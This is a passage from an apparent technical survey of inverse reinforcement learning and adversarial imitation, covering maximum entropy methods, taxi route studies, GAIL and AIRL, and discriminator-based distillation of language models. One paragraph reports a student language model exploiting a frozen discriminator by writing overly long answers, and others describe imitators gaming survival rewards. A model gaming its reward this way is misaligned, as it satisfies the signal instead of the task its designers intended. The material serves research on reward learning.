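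Ramachandran and Amir advise against using the most probable reward, because the posterior usually has several peaks and the highest may not represent the rest. They recommend the average reward over the posterior instead. A fixed policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return over the posterior equals its return under the average reward. The optimal policy for the average reward therefore has the highest expected return. The same argument applies to a new environment with known transition probabilities, as long as the posterior is sound.

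Computing that average exactly is impractical, so their algorithm samples rewards by a random walk. Each step changes the reward slightly and accepts or rejects the change according to the posterior. The algorithm replans only when the current policy stops being optimal. They tested it on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states, using two deliberately imperfect demonstrators. One had stopped learning too early, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Because the rewards were synthetic, they could compare the estimated rewards with the true ones. The estimates were closer than those of the 2000 algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less return. They did not test transfer, and they leave open how well a learned reward holds up if the learner's transition probabilities differ from the demonstrator's.

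### The least committed distribution over paths

Ziebart and colleagues started from Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, which many different policies, or mixtures of them, can achieve equally well. If the building had a second corridor with exactly the same features as route B, any division of trips between the two corridors would match equally well, and the features would give no reason to prefer either corridor.

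To settle such cases they applied the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes had proposed in 1957. Entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the possible paths ζ. The principle selects the most even distribution that satisfies the known constraints, so the two identical corridors get equal shares. If f(ζ) lists the feature totals of a path, the problem is

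maximize −Σ_ζ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

subject to Σ_ζ P(ζ) f(ζ) = μ_E and Σ_ζ P(ζ) = 1

To solve it, attach a multiplier to each constraint: a vector w to the features and a number c to the sum. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) must be zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + w · f(ζ) + c = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ_ζ exp(w · f(ζ))

The multipliers act as reward weights, even though the derivation did not use a reward. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

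It remains to find w. The average log-probability of the demonstrated paths is w · μ_E − log Z(w), and differentiating it gives

gradient = μ_E − Σ_ζ P(ζ) f(ζ)

The gradient is the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts predicted by the model. If the demonstrator crosses more blue tiles than the model predicts, the weight on tiles goes up. With both weights at zero, the model gives each of the three routes a probability of one third, so the predicted averages are 0.67 deliveries and 1.33 tiles per trip. The 100 demonstrated trips average 0.95 deliveries and 3.2 tiles. The gradient is therefore (0.28, 1.87), and the first step raises the weight on tiles much more than the weight on delivery.

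When the gradient reaches zero, the learner's expected features match the expert's, so the guarantee of Abbeel and Ng applies. The learner also gets one randomized policy instead of a mixture of several. If each action has only one possible outcome, the log-likelihood is concave in w, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

A city has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts in two passes. The backward pass starts from the possible end points and, for each state, adds up the exponentiated rewards of all paths from that state to those end points. An action's probability is its share of the state's sum. The forward pass starts at the initial state and uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state.

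### Where the randomness comes from

The Bayesian model of 2007 also uses exponentials, but it applies them to one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths to a destination, two of which share their first stretch of road. Both turns at the first junction lead to equally good paths, so the action-based model gives each turn a probability of 50 percent. The two paths that share a road then get 25 percent each, while the third gets 50 percent. The maximum entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. In the action-based model, the path with the highest reward may not be the most probable one.

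Equal thirds are not always more realistic. If the two paths that share a road differ only by a trip around one block, a driver may regard them as a single option. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out that shared roads correlate the attractions of different paths, and describe several extensions of the basic model that allow for this.

Economists had been using the same exponential formula since the 1970s under the name multinomial logit. Rawat and Rust show that it also follows if the demonstrator always picks the best option but responds to things the observer can't see. If these hidden influences have a particular bell-shaped distribution, skewed to one side, the choices look random exactly as the maximum entropy model predicts. They find it unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. In the Bayesian model of 2007, by contrast,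 they interpret the randomness as error. The formula therefore assigns a detour the same probability whether it is a slip or a sensible response to a wet floor the observer can't see.

### Chance outcomes and causal entropy

The path formula is exact only if the outcome of each action is certain. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its transitions, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behavior. When chance has a larger effect, the approximation makes gambles seem more appealing than they are.

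Suppose the cyclist can try a shortcut over a swing bridge. Half the time the bridge is in place and the trip is worth 4, and half the time it has swung aside for a boat and the trip is worth −4. Her ordinary route is always worth 2. The approximation gives the shortcut a weight of ½e⁴ + ½e⁻⁴ = 27.3 and the ordinary route a weight of e² = 7.4, so it predicts that she takes the shortcut 79 percent of the time, as if she could choose to find the bridge in place. Averaging the outcomes first gives the shortcut a value of 0 and a weight of 1, so the predicted share falls to 12 percent. If she takes the ordinary route 88 percent of the time, an observer who knows the shortcut's values and uses the approximation would infer that the ordinary route is worth 5.3 to her instead of 2.

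Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, replaced the approximation in 2009 with a first exact treatment of random transitions. The version that became standard came a year later from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The entropy of whole paths includes the randomness of the environment. Causal entropy counts only the randomness of the demonstrator's actions, each conditioned on what the demonstrator could have known at that moment. Maximizing it while matching the features gives

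Q(s, a) = E[V(s′) | s, a]

V(s) = w · φ(s) + log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′))

The first line averages over the possible next states before exponentiating, which removes the bias toward lucky outcomes. Replacing the log-sum in the second line with a maximum would turn the recursion into ordinary planning. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also prove that no other predictor restricted to the same information has a smaller worst-case log-loss (a penalty for giving low probability to what happens) over all behavior with the demonstrated features.

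One of their experiments tested the objection to margins directly. They generated five short flights of a simulated helicopter by adding noise to the actions of a good hovering controller, learned cost functions from these flights, and scored the results against the true cost, which they knew. The controller learned by maximum margin planning performed poorly, since no cost function had an optimal flight that matched the demonstrated features. The controller optimized for the causal entropy cost did at least as well as the demonstrations and often better. In a second test, three simulated agents chased and evaded one another on a small grid where moves sometimes failed. The causal model predicted their actions consistently better than a model that handled chance the earlier way.

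Maximizing causal entropy and maximizing likelihood, which Rawat and Rust describe as equivalent, can give different results when data is finite and transitions are random. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) compares maximum likelihood with the min-max problem on which causal entropy IRL is based. The two agree given unlimited data, or on any data if actions have certain outcomes. They can differ otherwise because the demonstrator's recorded features depend partly on chance. The likelihood can then also have local maxima where a search can get stuck, while the min-max problem remains convex.

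### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues developed their method to model how drivers choose routes. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and divided it into about 13,000 trips. Each of the road network's more than 300,000 segments was a state. A path's features were its miles on each type of road, at each speed level and with each number of lanes, and its number of turns of each kind. The model used one set of weights for all drivers and destinations.

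They dropped about 30 percent of the trips for being too short, too roundabout or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest, and tested on the remaining 7,403. Each model predicted the route of each test trip from its start and destination.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
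| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based probabilities, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-based probabilities, cheapest route under the learned weights | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum entropy did best on both measures, and the differences were statistically significant. Of its lead of 3.5 points over maximum margin planning in distance matched, about 2.5 points were already present in the action-based model. Most of the improvement therefore came with the change from margins to probabilities, and the treatment of whole paths added about one point. (Rawat and Rust describe the result as correctly predicting nearly 80 percent of paths, but that figure is the average overlap. Only 53 percent of the predictions matched at least nine tenths of the route.)

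Better features helped at least as much as a better selection rule. In a second study from 2008, Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion to the model. According to their 2009 review, the average overlap rose to 82.6 percent, and 61.0 percent of trips matched for at least 90 percent of their distance.

These figures measure how well the model predicts routes, not whether it recovered the drivers' true reward, which nobody knows. The test trips came from the same drivers, streets and weeks as the training trips. If taxi drivers prefer wide roads because they are fast, and wide roads in Pittsburgh usually are fast, a reward for width predicts their routes almost as well as a reward for speed. The two rewards would favor different routes if the city lowered the speed limit on wide roads. Tran and colleagues warn that a route model whose reward reproduces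 current behavior may still give unreliable predictions about a new toll or a road closure.

### Identical demonstrations lead back to the margin

In the original delivery example, the demonstrator takes route A every time. Under the probability model, the probability of A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4b) + e^(−(d + 4b)))

Raising either weight always increases the likelihood. With d = 0, A's probability is 96.5 percent at b = 1 and 99.9 percent at b = 2, but it never reaches 100 percent. So no finite weights maximize the likelihood, and the search never converges.

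The direction in which the weights grow still determines what the robot does. The demonstrated features are (1, 4), so the gradient is

gradient for d = P(C)

gradient for b = 4 × (P(B) + P(C))

Since B is e^d times as likely as C, the weight on tiles grows 4(1 + e^d) times as fast as the weight on delivery. This factor is 8 when the weights are zero and increases as d grows, so the ratio d/b starts at 1/8 and falls toward zero. The robot would need a ratio above 5 to choose route E in the new building, so it chooses D at every stage of training and delivers nothing.

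The weights are drifting toward d = 0 with all the weight on tiles, which is the direction the largest-margin rule chose. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a general version of this for logistic regression, a classifier built on the same exponential formula. If some choice of weights classifies all the data correctly, gradient descent makes the weights ever larger while their direction approaches that of the largest margin. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) restates the result for choices among more than two classes, which is closer to a choice among routes. Convergence is very slow, and in the delivery example each further unit of b takes about 55 times as long as the one before.

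Penalizing the size of the weights keeps them finite, but Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003) had already shown that as such a penalty shrinks toward zero, the solution again approaches the largest margin. For the delivery robot, even a strong penalty doesn't make delivery outweigh the tiles. If the penalty is proportional to d² + b², the best weights satisfy b = 4(1 + e^d) × d, so tiles always get at least eight times the weight of delivery. If the penalty is proportional to |d| + |b|, which corresponds to a Laplacian prior, delivery gets no weight.

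This drift is usually good for classifiers. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses it to explain why they work well on new data, since a large margin comes with a guarantee of accuracy. Such guarantees assume that the new data resemble the old, but the routes in the robot's second building have different combinations of features.

A Bayesian observer with outside knowledge can do better, but only for a limited number of demonstrations. Suppose the observer suspects that floor color hardly matters, and so gives the delivery weight a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 and each tile weight one with a standard deviation of 0.1. With α = 1, the most probable weights favor E until the demonstrator has taken A 24 times, and then they favor D. Each repetition of A adds evidence that the demonstrator cares about tiles, because under this model a demonstrator who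 didn't would have taken B about half the time.

### What the detours reveal

The demonstrator who sometimes takes B and C provides more information. Dividing the probabilities of two routes cancels the shared denominator, so

d = log(P(B) / P(C))

4b = log(P(A) / P(B))

With 80 trips by A, 15 by B and 5 by C, d = log 3 = 1.10 and b = ¼ log(80/15) = 0.42. These weights are finite and reproduce the proportions exactly, but they still favor D, by 2.51 to 1.52. With 80, 19 and 1 trips, d = 2.94 and b = 0.36, which favor E.

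| Trips by A, B, C | d | b | Return of D | Return of E | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 15, 5 | 1.10 | 0.42 | 2.51 | 1.52 | D |
| 80, 17, 3 | 1.73 | 0.39 | 2.32 | 2.12 | D |
| 80, 18, 2 | 2.20 | 0.37 | 2.24 | 2.57 | E |
| 80, 19, 1 | 2.94 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 3.30 | E |
| 80, 20, 0 | no upper limit | 0.35 | 2.08 | no upper limit | E |

The demonstrator favors route A in every row. From this preference alone, an observer can learn only that the other routes are no better. How often the demonstrator takes each of the other routes shows how much worse they are, which a planner needs to know to weigh tiles against deliveries. B and C both lack tiles and differ only in whether the parcel arrives, so how much less often the demonstrator takes C than B measures the value of delivery. If the demonstrator always takes A, an observer cannot make this comparison.

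This works even if the demonstrator never fails. In the last row he always delivers but takes B on a fifth of his trips. The weight on delivery then grows without limit while the weight on tiles stays at 0.35, so the direction of the weights approaches that of the true reward. Seeing B helps because it shows that the demonstrator accepts a route without tiles, while C never occurs.

However, the robot's choice switches between the second and third rows, where only one trip out of 100 moved from C to B. A demonstrator who fails 2.5 percent of the time could easily produce either row by chance. More trips reduce this noise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when the features and the environment determine the weights uniquely, the squared error of the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. The estimates converge to the weights that fit best, which are the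 true ones only if the demonstrator chooses as the model assumes.

In this example he doesn't. A demonstrator who cared only about delivery and chose by the exponential formula would take A and B equally often. Under the model, only a liking for tiles can explain why he takes A more often, although the cause may be habit or the position of a door. The perfect fit isn't evidence for the model's explanation, because two weights can reproduce any proportions of three routes as long as each route occurs at least once. Even the weights in the 80, 19, 1 row, which send the robot down route E, would make it give up a delivery for a route with nine more blue tiles.

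## Learning a reward by telling the demonstrator from the imitator (2016–2026)

Most methods up to 2010 relied on features that a designer had chosen, and many solved a new planning problem for each candidate reward. Neither is practical for a walking robot with hundreds of sensor readings in its state and unknown transition probabilities. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaced both with a classifier called a discriminator, which learns to tell the demonstrator's actions from the imitator's. The imitator earns a reward for actions that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. The idea came from generative adversarial networks, which had produced realistic images since 2014 by training an image generator against a classifier that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones.

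### The alternating updates

Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the demonstrator, rather than the imitator, took action a in state s. (Ho and Ermon defined D as the probability that the imitator took the action, but later papers mostly reversed this convention.) Training repeats three steps.

1. The imitator, a neural network policy, acts in the environment and produces a batch of states and actions.
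2. The discriminator, a second neural network, adjusts its weights so that D rises on the demonstrator's actions and falls on the imitator's.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the imitator's policy slightly so that it collects more of the reward −log(1 − D).

Each round therefore needs only a small improvement in the policy, whereas earlier methods solved the whole planning problem.

To see what this reward measures, let ρ_E(s, a) be how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and let ρ_I(s, a) be the same for the imitator. With unlimited data, the best possible discriminator is

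D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_I)

and therefore

−log(1 − D) = log(1 + ρ_E / ρ_I)

The reward is high for actions that the imitator takes less often than the demonstrator does, and close to zero for actions that the demonstrator hardly ever takes.

Ho and Ermon derived their method from causal entropy IRL. They proved that inferring a reward with a penalty on its values, then optimizing a policy for that reward, yields visit frequencies close to the demonstrator's. The penalty determines how closeness is measured. Without a penalty, the frequencies match exactly. This is a poor goal when there are few recordings, because the imitator must avoid everything the recordings lack. If the reward must be a weighted sum of given features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, the result is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that allows any reward that has the same sign everywhere.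 With this penalty, closeness is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of frequencies are identical.

They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. The demonstrators were policies trained on each task's true cost function, so the imitators could be scored exactly. On the harder tasks, the method almost always reached at least 70 percent of the demonstrator's performance, whatever the number of recordings. On the humanoid, it equaled the demonstrator every time, while direct copying never exceeded 60 percent. Feature matching did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant". Direct copying did better than the method only on a task in which an arm reaches for a target, where it needed fewer recordings.

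### A reward that flattens out

These results concern the imitator's behavior in the demonstrator's own environment, not the learned reward. Once the imitator matches the demonstrator, ρ_E / ρ_I is 1 for every action, so D is 0.5 and the reward is log 2 ≈ 0.69 whatever the imitator does. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the discriminator is unsuitable as a reward because a constant reward is degenerate.

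The selection rule here resembles margin maximization. In each round, the discriminator is trained to find the reward that best separates the demonstrator from the current imitator. When the two behave identically, no reward can separate them, so the learned reward no longer carries information once imitation succeeds.

Suppose the delivery robot starts by choosing among routes A, B and C at random, while the demonstrator always takes A. If we treat each route as a single action, the ratio for A is 3 and its reward is log 4 = 1.39. Routes B and C both earn log 1 = 0 because the demonstrator never takes them, so B gets no credit for delivering the parcel. As the robot shifts toward A, the reward for A falls to 0.69. By the end of training, the robot imitates the demonstrator perfectly, and the discriminator no longer receives any examples of B or C.

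In the new building, the discriminator's output for routes D and E depends on which features of A it learned to use. A and B differ only in their blue tiles, so a discriminator that scores routes by a weighted sum of the two features must put weight on the tiles. The tiles also separate A from C, so it needs no weight on delivery. A reward based only on the tiles fits the data but not the task. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) centers on this distinction, and its protagonist-antagonist method trains a policy against many candidate rewards at once.

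### Separating the reward from the dynamics

Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that would still be useful after training, including in places where actions have different effects. Their method, adversarial IRL, builds the imitator's own policy π into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The imitator's probability π(a | s) is known, so training only has to find f. When the imitator matches the demonstrator, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires exp(f) = π(a | s). So f becomes the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy rather than a constant. The imitator's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). The second term rewards varied behavior, as causal entropy does.

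A log-policy reward mostly tells a learner to repeat the demonstrator's actions, and Fu and colleagues found that it transferred badly. They therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state. The function g is supposed to capture the reward, while h absorbs any potential-based shaping. After training, the designer keeps g and discards h.

In this version g can depend only on the state. If the cyclist were instead rewarded for the action "head for the towpath", the reward might only reflect that this action used to lead to the towpath. If the gate then closed for good and the same action always left her on the road, she would still earn the reward. A reward for being on the towpath avoids this problem, because she collects it only if she gets there.

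Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, each action's outcome is certain, the demonstrator behaves as the causal entropy model predicts, and a condition they call decomposability holds. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and decomposability requires chains of such links to connect all the states. The cyclist's two states are linked because from the towpath she may be on either the towpath or the road a minute later. A knight on a chessboard violates the condition because every move changes the color of its square. It lands on white every other move whatever it does, so its moves can't reveal whether white squares carry a bonus.

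### New mazes, weaker legs

In the first test, Fu and colleagues generated random decision processes with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward in only one state. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, even though the transitions were random. When they changed the transition probabilities, the recovered reward still led to optimal behavior. A version whose reward also depended on the action did only slightly better than choosing at random.

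Next, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training it had to pass to the left of a wall, and in the test it had to pass to the right. Only the state-only version reached the goal consistently. The rewards that depended on actions favored the old path, which the wall now blocked.

In the hardest test, Fu and colleagues trained on demonstrations of an ant running forward, then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. Optimizing the state-only reward produced a new gait, in which the ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs. The ant scored 130.3 on average over five runs. The policy from generative adversarial imitation learning, transferred unchanged, scored −58.8, and an earlier adversarial method that judged whole trajectories scored −43.4 with its own state-only reward. The learned reward transferred well enough to get the ant moving, but the ant scored less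 than half of the 315.5 reached by training directly on the true reward.

Restricting the reward to states also lowers performance when the environment does not change. On the Half-Cheetah running task, adversarial IRL scored 1,839.8 when its reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it could not, while the demonstrator scored 1,811.2. A state-only reward cannot penalize effort, for example.

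The changes to the walls and legs altered where actions led, but the goal looked the same as before. In the delivery robot's new building, actions work normally, but blue tiles and deliveries no longer go together. Being on a blue tile and having delivered the parcel are both part of the robot's state, so a state-only reward can favor either. The proof doesn't help, because a demonstrator who cared only about delivery and followed the causal entropy model would take B as often as A. This demonstrator always takes A, so f is log 1 = 0 for A and falls without limit for B.

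*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced small diagnostic tasks that each isolate one such weakness. In one task, the demonstrator starts at the root of a tree and goes right twice to reach the best leaf, worth 2 points. The learner starts one step down the left branch, where going left earns 1 point and going right loses 1. The demonstrations contain no information about these two leaves. Methods whose reward depended on actions did worse than random because they had learned that going right is good. State-only rewards, including that of adversarial IRL, raised performance only to about the random level. A method that used comparisons between the learner's own attempts solved the task easily.

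Freire and colleagues also tested the older weakness with chance outcomes. In their test, a risky shortcut led to the goal half the time and to a loss of 100 points the other half. The 2008 maximum entropy method did poorly and the causal entropy method did well, as the theory predicts.

### When the sign decides

Either −log(1 − D) or log D can serve as the imitator's reward because both rise with D, but the first is always positive and the second is always negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that this difference in sign can matter more than anything the discriminator has learned. Most implementations give no reward after an episode ends, so the imitator gains by prolonging the episode when every step's reward is positive and by ending it early when every step's reward is negative.

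The table compares good imitation with an obvious failure in two example tasks, both with a discount factor of 0.99. In one task the demonstrator finishes in 10 steps, and in the other the demonstrator keeps going indefinitely, as when a robot has to stay upright.

| Task | Behavior | D at each step | Return with −log(1 − D) | Return with log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish quickly | Finish in 10 steps | 0.5 | 6.6 | −6.6 |
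| Finish quickly | Circle forever | 0.1 | 10.5 | −230 |
| Keep going | Keep going forever | 0.5 | 69.3 | −69.3 |
| Keep going | Quit after one step | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.6 |

With −log(1 − D), ten steps at D = 0.5 earn 0.69 each, or 6.6 in total after discounting. Circling earns only 0.105 a step, but over unlimited time its discounted total is 10.5. The imitator therefore circles, although the discriminator assigns only a 10 percent probability that this behavior came from the demonstrator. Circling has the higher total whenever its D is above about 0.064. With log D, the imitator finishes the first task correctly but quits the second at once, although the discriminator assigns only a 1 percent probability that quitting came from the demonstrator.

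A better discriminator doesn't necessarily help. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the demonstrator goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal, while an imitator goes back from the second state to the first once before finishing. The optimal discriminator gives the step back a reward of zero because the demonstrator never takes it. But the imitator moves from the first state to the second twice and collects the reward each time, so its return is 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the demonstrator.

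Adversarial IRL's reward formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognizes the imitator. At D = 0.1, the reward is about −2.2 per step. Kostrikov and colleagues report that imitators often learned to end the episode early to avoid these negative rewards.

On tasks where a robot must stay upright, the bias also makes a high score weak evidence that the method has inferred a reward. Kostrikov and colleagues tested an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for everything on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that is supposed to stay upright and move. With the positive formula, the robot still reached about a third of the demonstrator's score, more than a robot trained to copy the demonstrations directly. It had learned from the constant bonus for surviving, without any demonstrations.

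Their repair treats the end of an episode as a separate state, called an absorbing state, in which the agent then stays forever. The discriminator learns a reward for this state from both sets of recordings, as it does for any other state. If the demonstrator and the imitator both finish, D is 0.5 there too, so finishing the first task now earns 69.3 in total, which is more than circling earns. In the second task the demonstrator never reaches the absorbing state. If D is 0.01 there, quitting gives a total reward of about −460 with log D, while carrying on gives −69.3. In a test with a simulated robot arm and 600 human demonstrations, the positive formula failed completely without the repair, while the repaired method quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

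Two years later the bias was still present in widely used code. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning on a task in which the agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. When every step earned a point, two implementations matched the demonstrator and the third did worse than random. When they changed only the sign of the true reward, so that every step lost a point, the results were reversed.

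Researchers were still studying which formula to use in 2025. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) separates the estimate of ρ_E / ρ_I from the function that turns this ratio into a reward, and uses a language model to search for better functions. The function it found improved performance and also worked with policy-learning algorithms not used in the search.

### Blocks on the table

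With images as input, a discriminator can use thousands of details to tell the imitator from the demonstrator, and many of them have nothing to do with the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain why the problem gets worse as the imitator improves. At first, the discriminator can recognize the imitator by its failure to do the task. As the imitator's behavior approaches the demonstrator's, this difference shrinks, and the discriminator has to rely more on the remaining differences, such as the lighting or the starting position of an object. The imitator may be unable to control these, and then the reward gives it no useful direction.

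They tested this with simulated robot arms and 100 human demonstrations per task. The arm earned one point for every time step in which the task was complete, up to 200. One task was to lift a red block. A second version added two blocks to the table that the arm could ignore. Generative adversarial imitation learning, with an addition that stops episodes early, scored about 165 on the first version and about 30 on the second. Direct copying did about equally well on both, so the extra blocks had not made the lifting itself much harder.

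The discriminator had memorized where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues checked this with 25 held-out demonstrations. The discriminator scored the training demonstrations close to 1 but the held-out ones below 0.5, as if the imitator had produced them. The imitator did much better when its training episodes started with the blocks in positions taken from the demonstrations, because the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the two apart.

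Their remedy uses pairs of images that should not differ in any way that matters to the task. These come from the first 10 frames of each episode, before the demonstrator or the imitator has done anything. If the discriminator can tell these early frames apart, it must be using irrelevant details, and training then pushes it in the opposite direction until its accuracy on them falls below one half. With this change, the score was about 155 without the extra blocks and about 180 with them. The method also handled a change in the gripper's color.

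It also relied on image variation and early stopping. All these experiments randomly varied the brightness, cropping and rotation of the images during training, and without this variation the score with extra blocks fell from about 180 to about 10. The early stopping restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed high for several steps. This keeps successes rare in the imitator's recordings, so success still distinguishes the demonstrator from the imitator.

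The early frames help only with irrelevant details that are visible before the task begins. The delivery robot crosses the blue tiles later, so its first frames look the same on every route and don't train the discriminator to ignore tiles. Żołna and colleagues say that designers can construct other sets of images if they know which aspects of the data are irrelevant. For the robot, designers would have to supply the fact that the tiles don't matter, which the demonstrations leave out.

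### Language models as imitators

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models in the same way. A common aim is distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher". If the teacher is a commercial product, the student's developers can usually see its text but not the probabilities behind it. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a discriminator to score the teacher's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt, and uses its score as the student's reward. The paper trains five open models on GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts.

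On 500 new prompts from the same source, with another language model as the judge, adversarial training raised the score of the largest student, which has 14 billion parameters, from 50.0 to 52.1. Ordinary copying of the teacher's answers raised it to 50.6, and the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. The student's lead over its teacher is only 0.4 points, and the judge probably can't measure differences at this level. Human raters also preferred the adversarially trained students, which won more than half the time and lost less than 30 percent of the time in almost all comparisons.

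Ye and colleagues' more revealing experiment for reward inference compared a discriminator that kept learning with a frozen one. They trained the frozen one on the answers of a single fixed student, then used it as an ordinary reward to train a new student. After about 300 steps, the new student was exploiting it by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, unlike anything the teacher wrote. The survival bias can't explain this, because the discriminator scores each answer once, at the end. More likely, the fixed student had never written such long answers, so the discriminator had never learned to give them low scores. The discriminator that kept learning stayed stable for thousands of steps.

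Continued training therefore protects the student, but it doesn't produce a finished reward that someone could safely optimize elsewhere. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the discriminator's reward depends on which student answers it trained against. The paper's method keeps some comparisons in the training data as the student changes, which makes the reward more stable. Abbeel and Ng's weights similarly depended on the candidates already tried.

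The balance between the two models is also delicate at the start of training. Ye and colleagues first train both for one pass through the data, the student by copying and the discriminator by comparing answers. Without the discriminator's warm-up, a student with 7 billion parameters scored 49.0 instead of 50.8, slightly below the 49.2 it reached by copying alone. *SODA* (2026) lists the warm-up among the method's requirements. *TAD* (2026), which applies discriminator rewards to models that control robots, does not warm up the discriminator separately. Its student starts from other demonstrations and may not resemble the teacher at all, so a discriminator that easily separates the two at first may have learned little about the task. The student's actions also change what it observes next, and therefore what the discriminator learns from.

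The flat reward at the end of training has also recurred in recent work. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses experts' answers to train a language model to reason, without a program that checks whether the model's answers are correct. The same model also acts as a critic, which at first had to label single answers as the expert's or the model's. As the model's answers became more like the expert's, the critic could only guess, so its rewards became random and training became unstable.

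Cai and colleagues therefore show the critic both answers to a question and let it declare a tie, which gives the model and the critic a fixed partial reward. They also keep all earlier answers and mix some into the critic's training so that it doesn't forget old mistakes. On a number puzzle, their method was 13.7 points more accurate than the best alternative without a checker, and almost as accurate as with one. On a set of mathematics problems, the gain was 8.2 points. In poetry, where no checker exists, the model's win rate against the experts' poems rose by 19.1 points, with GPT-5 as the judge. Allowing ties makes the signal steadier, but if every comparison ends in a tie, every answer again earns the same reward.

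It is still unclear how far a learned discriminator can be reused after training. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares methods partly by whether their reward can also rank finished answers, and gives adversarial distillation only a qualified yes.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the discriminator for only part of the reward. It keeps a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct, and adds a discriminator reward for resembling human demonstrations, to cover qualities that the verifier doesn't check. For the delivery robot, the verifier could be a sensor that confirms the parcel's arrival. In the new building, it would give 1 to route E and 0 to route D, so the robot would take E as long as the designers gave this signal more weight than the reward the discriminator adds for five extra blue tiles.

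## What behavior can and cannot reveal about a reward (2016–2026)

Demonstrations do not fully determine a reward, even for an observer who knows the demonstrator's policy exactly, so every method so far has had to choose one. Theorists have worked out how much remains undetermined. How much this ambiguity matters depends on whether the observer wants to recover the reward itself, reproduce the demonstrator's policy, or plan in an environment where actions have different effects.

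### Rewards that cancel along the way

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can give a learning agent without changing the policy that is best for it. Their answer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

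This change is potential shaping. Along a trajectory s_0, s_1, s_2, …, the discounted additions come to

(γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)) + γ(γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)) + γ²(γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)) + … = −Φ(s_0)

The first step adds γΦ(s_1) and the second subtracts it, the second adds γ²Φ(s_2) and the third subtracts it, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s_0). If the episode ends, the final state must have a potential of zero, or its discounted potential will remain in the sum too. Every policy that starts in s_0 loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The terms cancel on each path separately, so the result holds for any transition probabilities.

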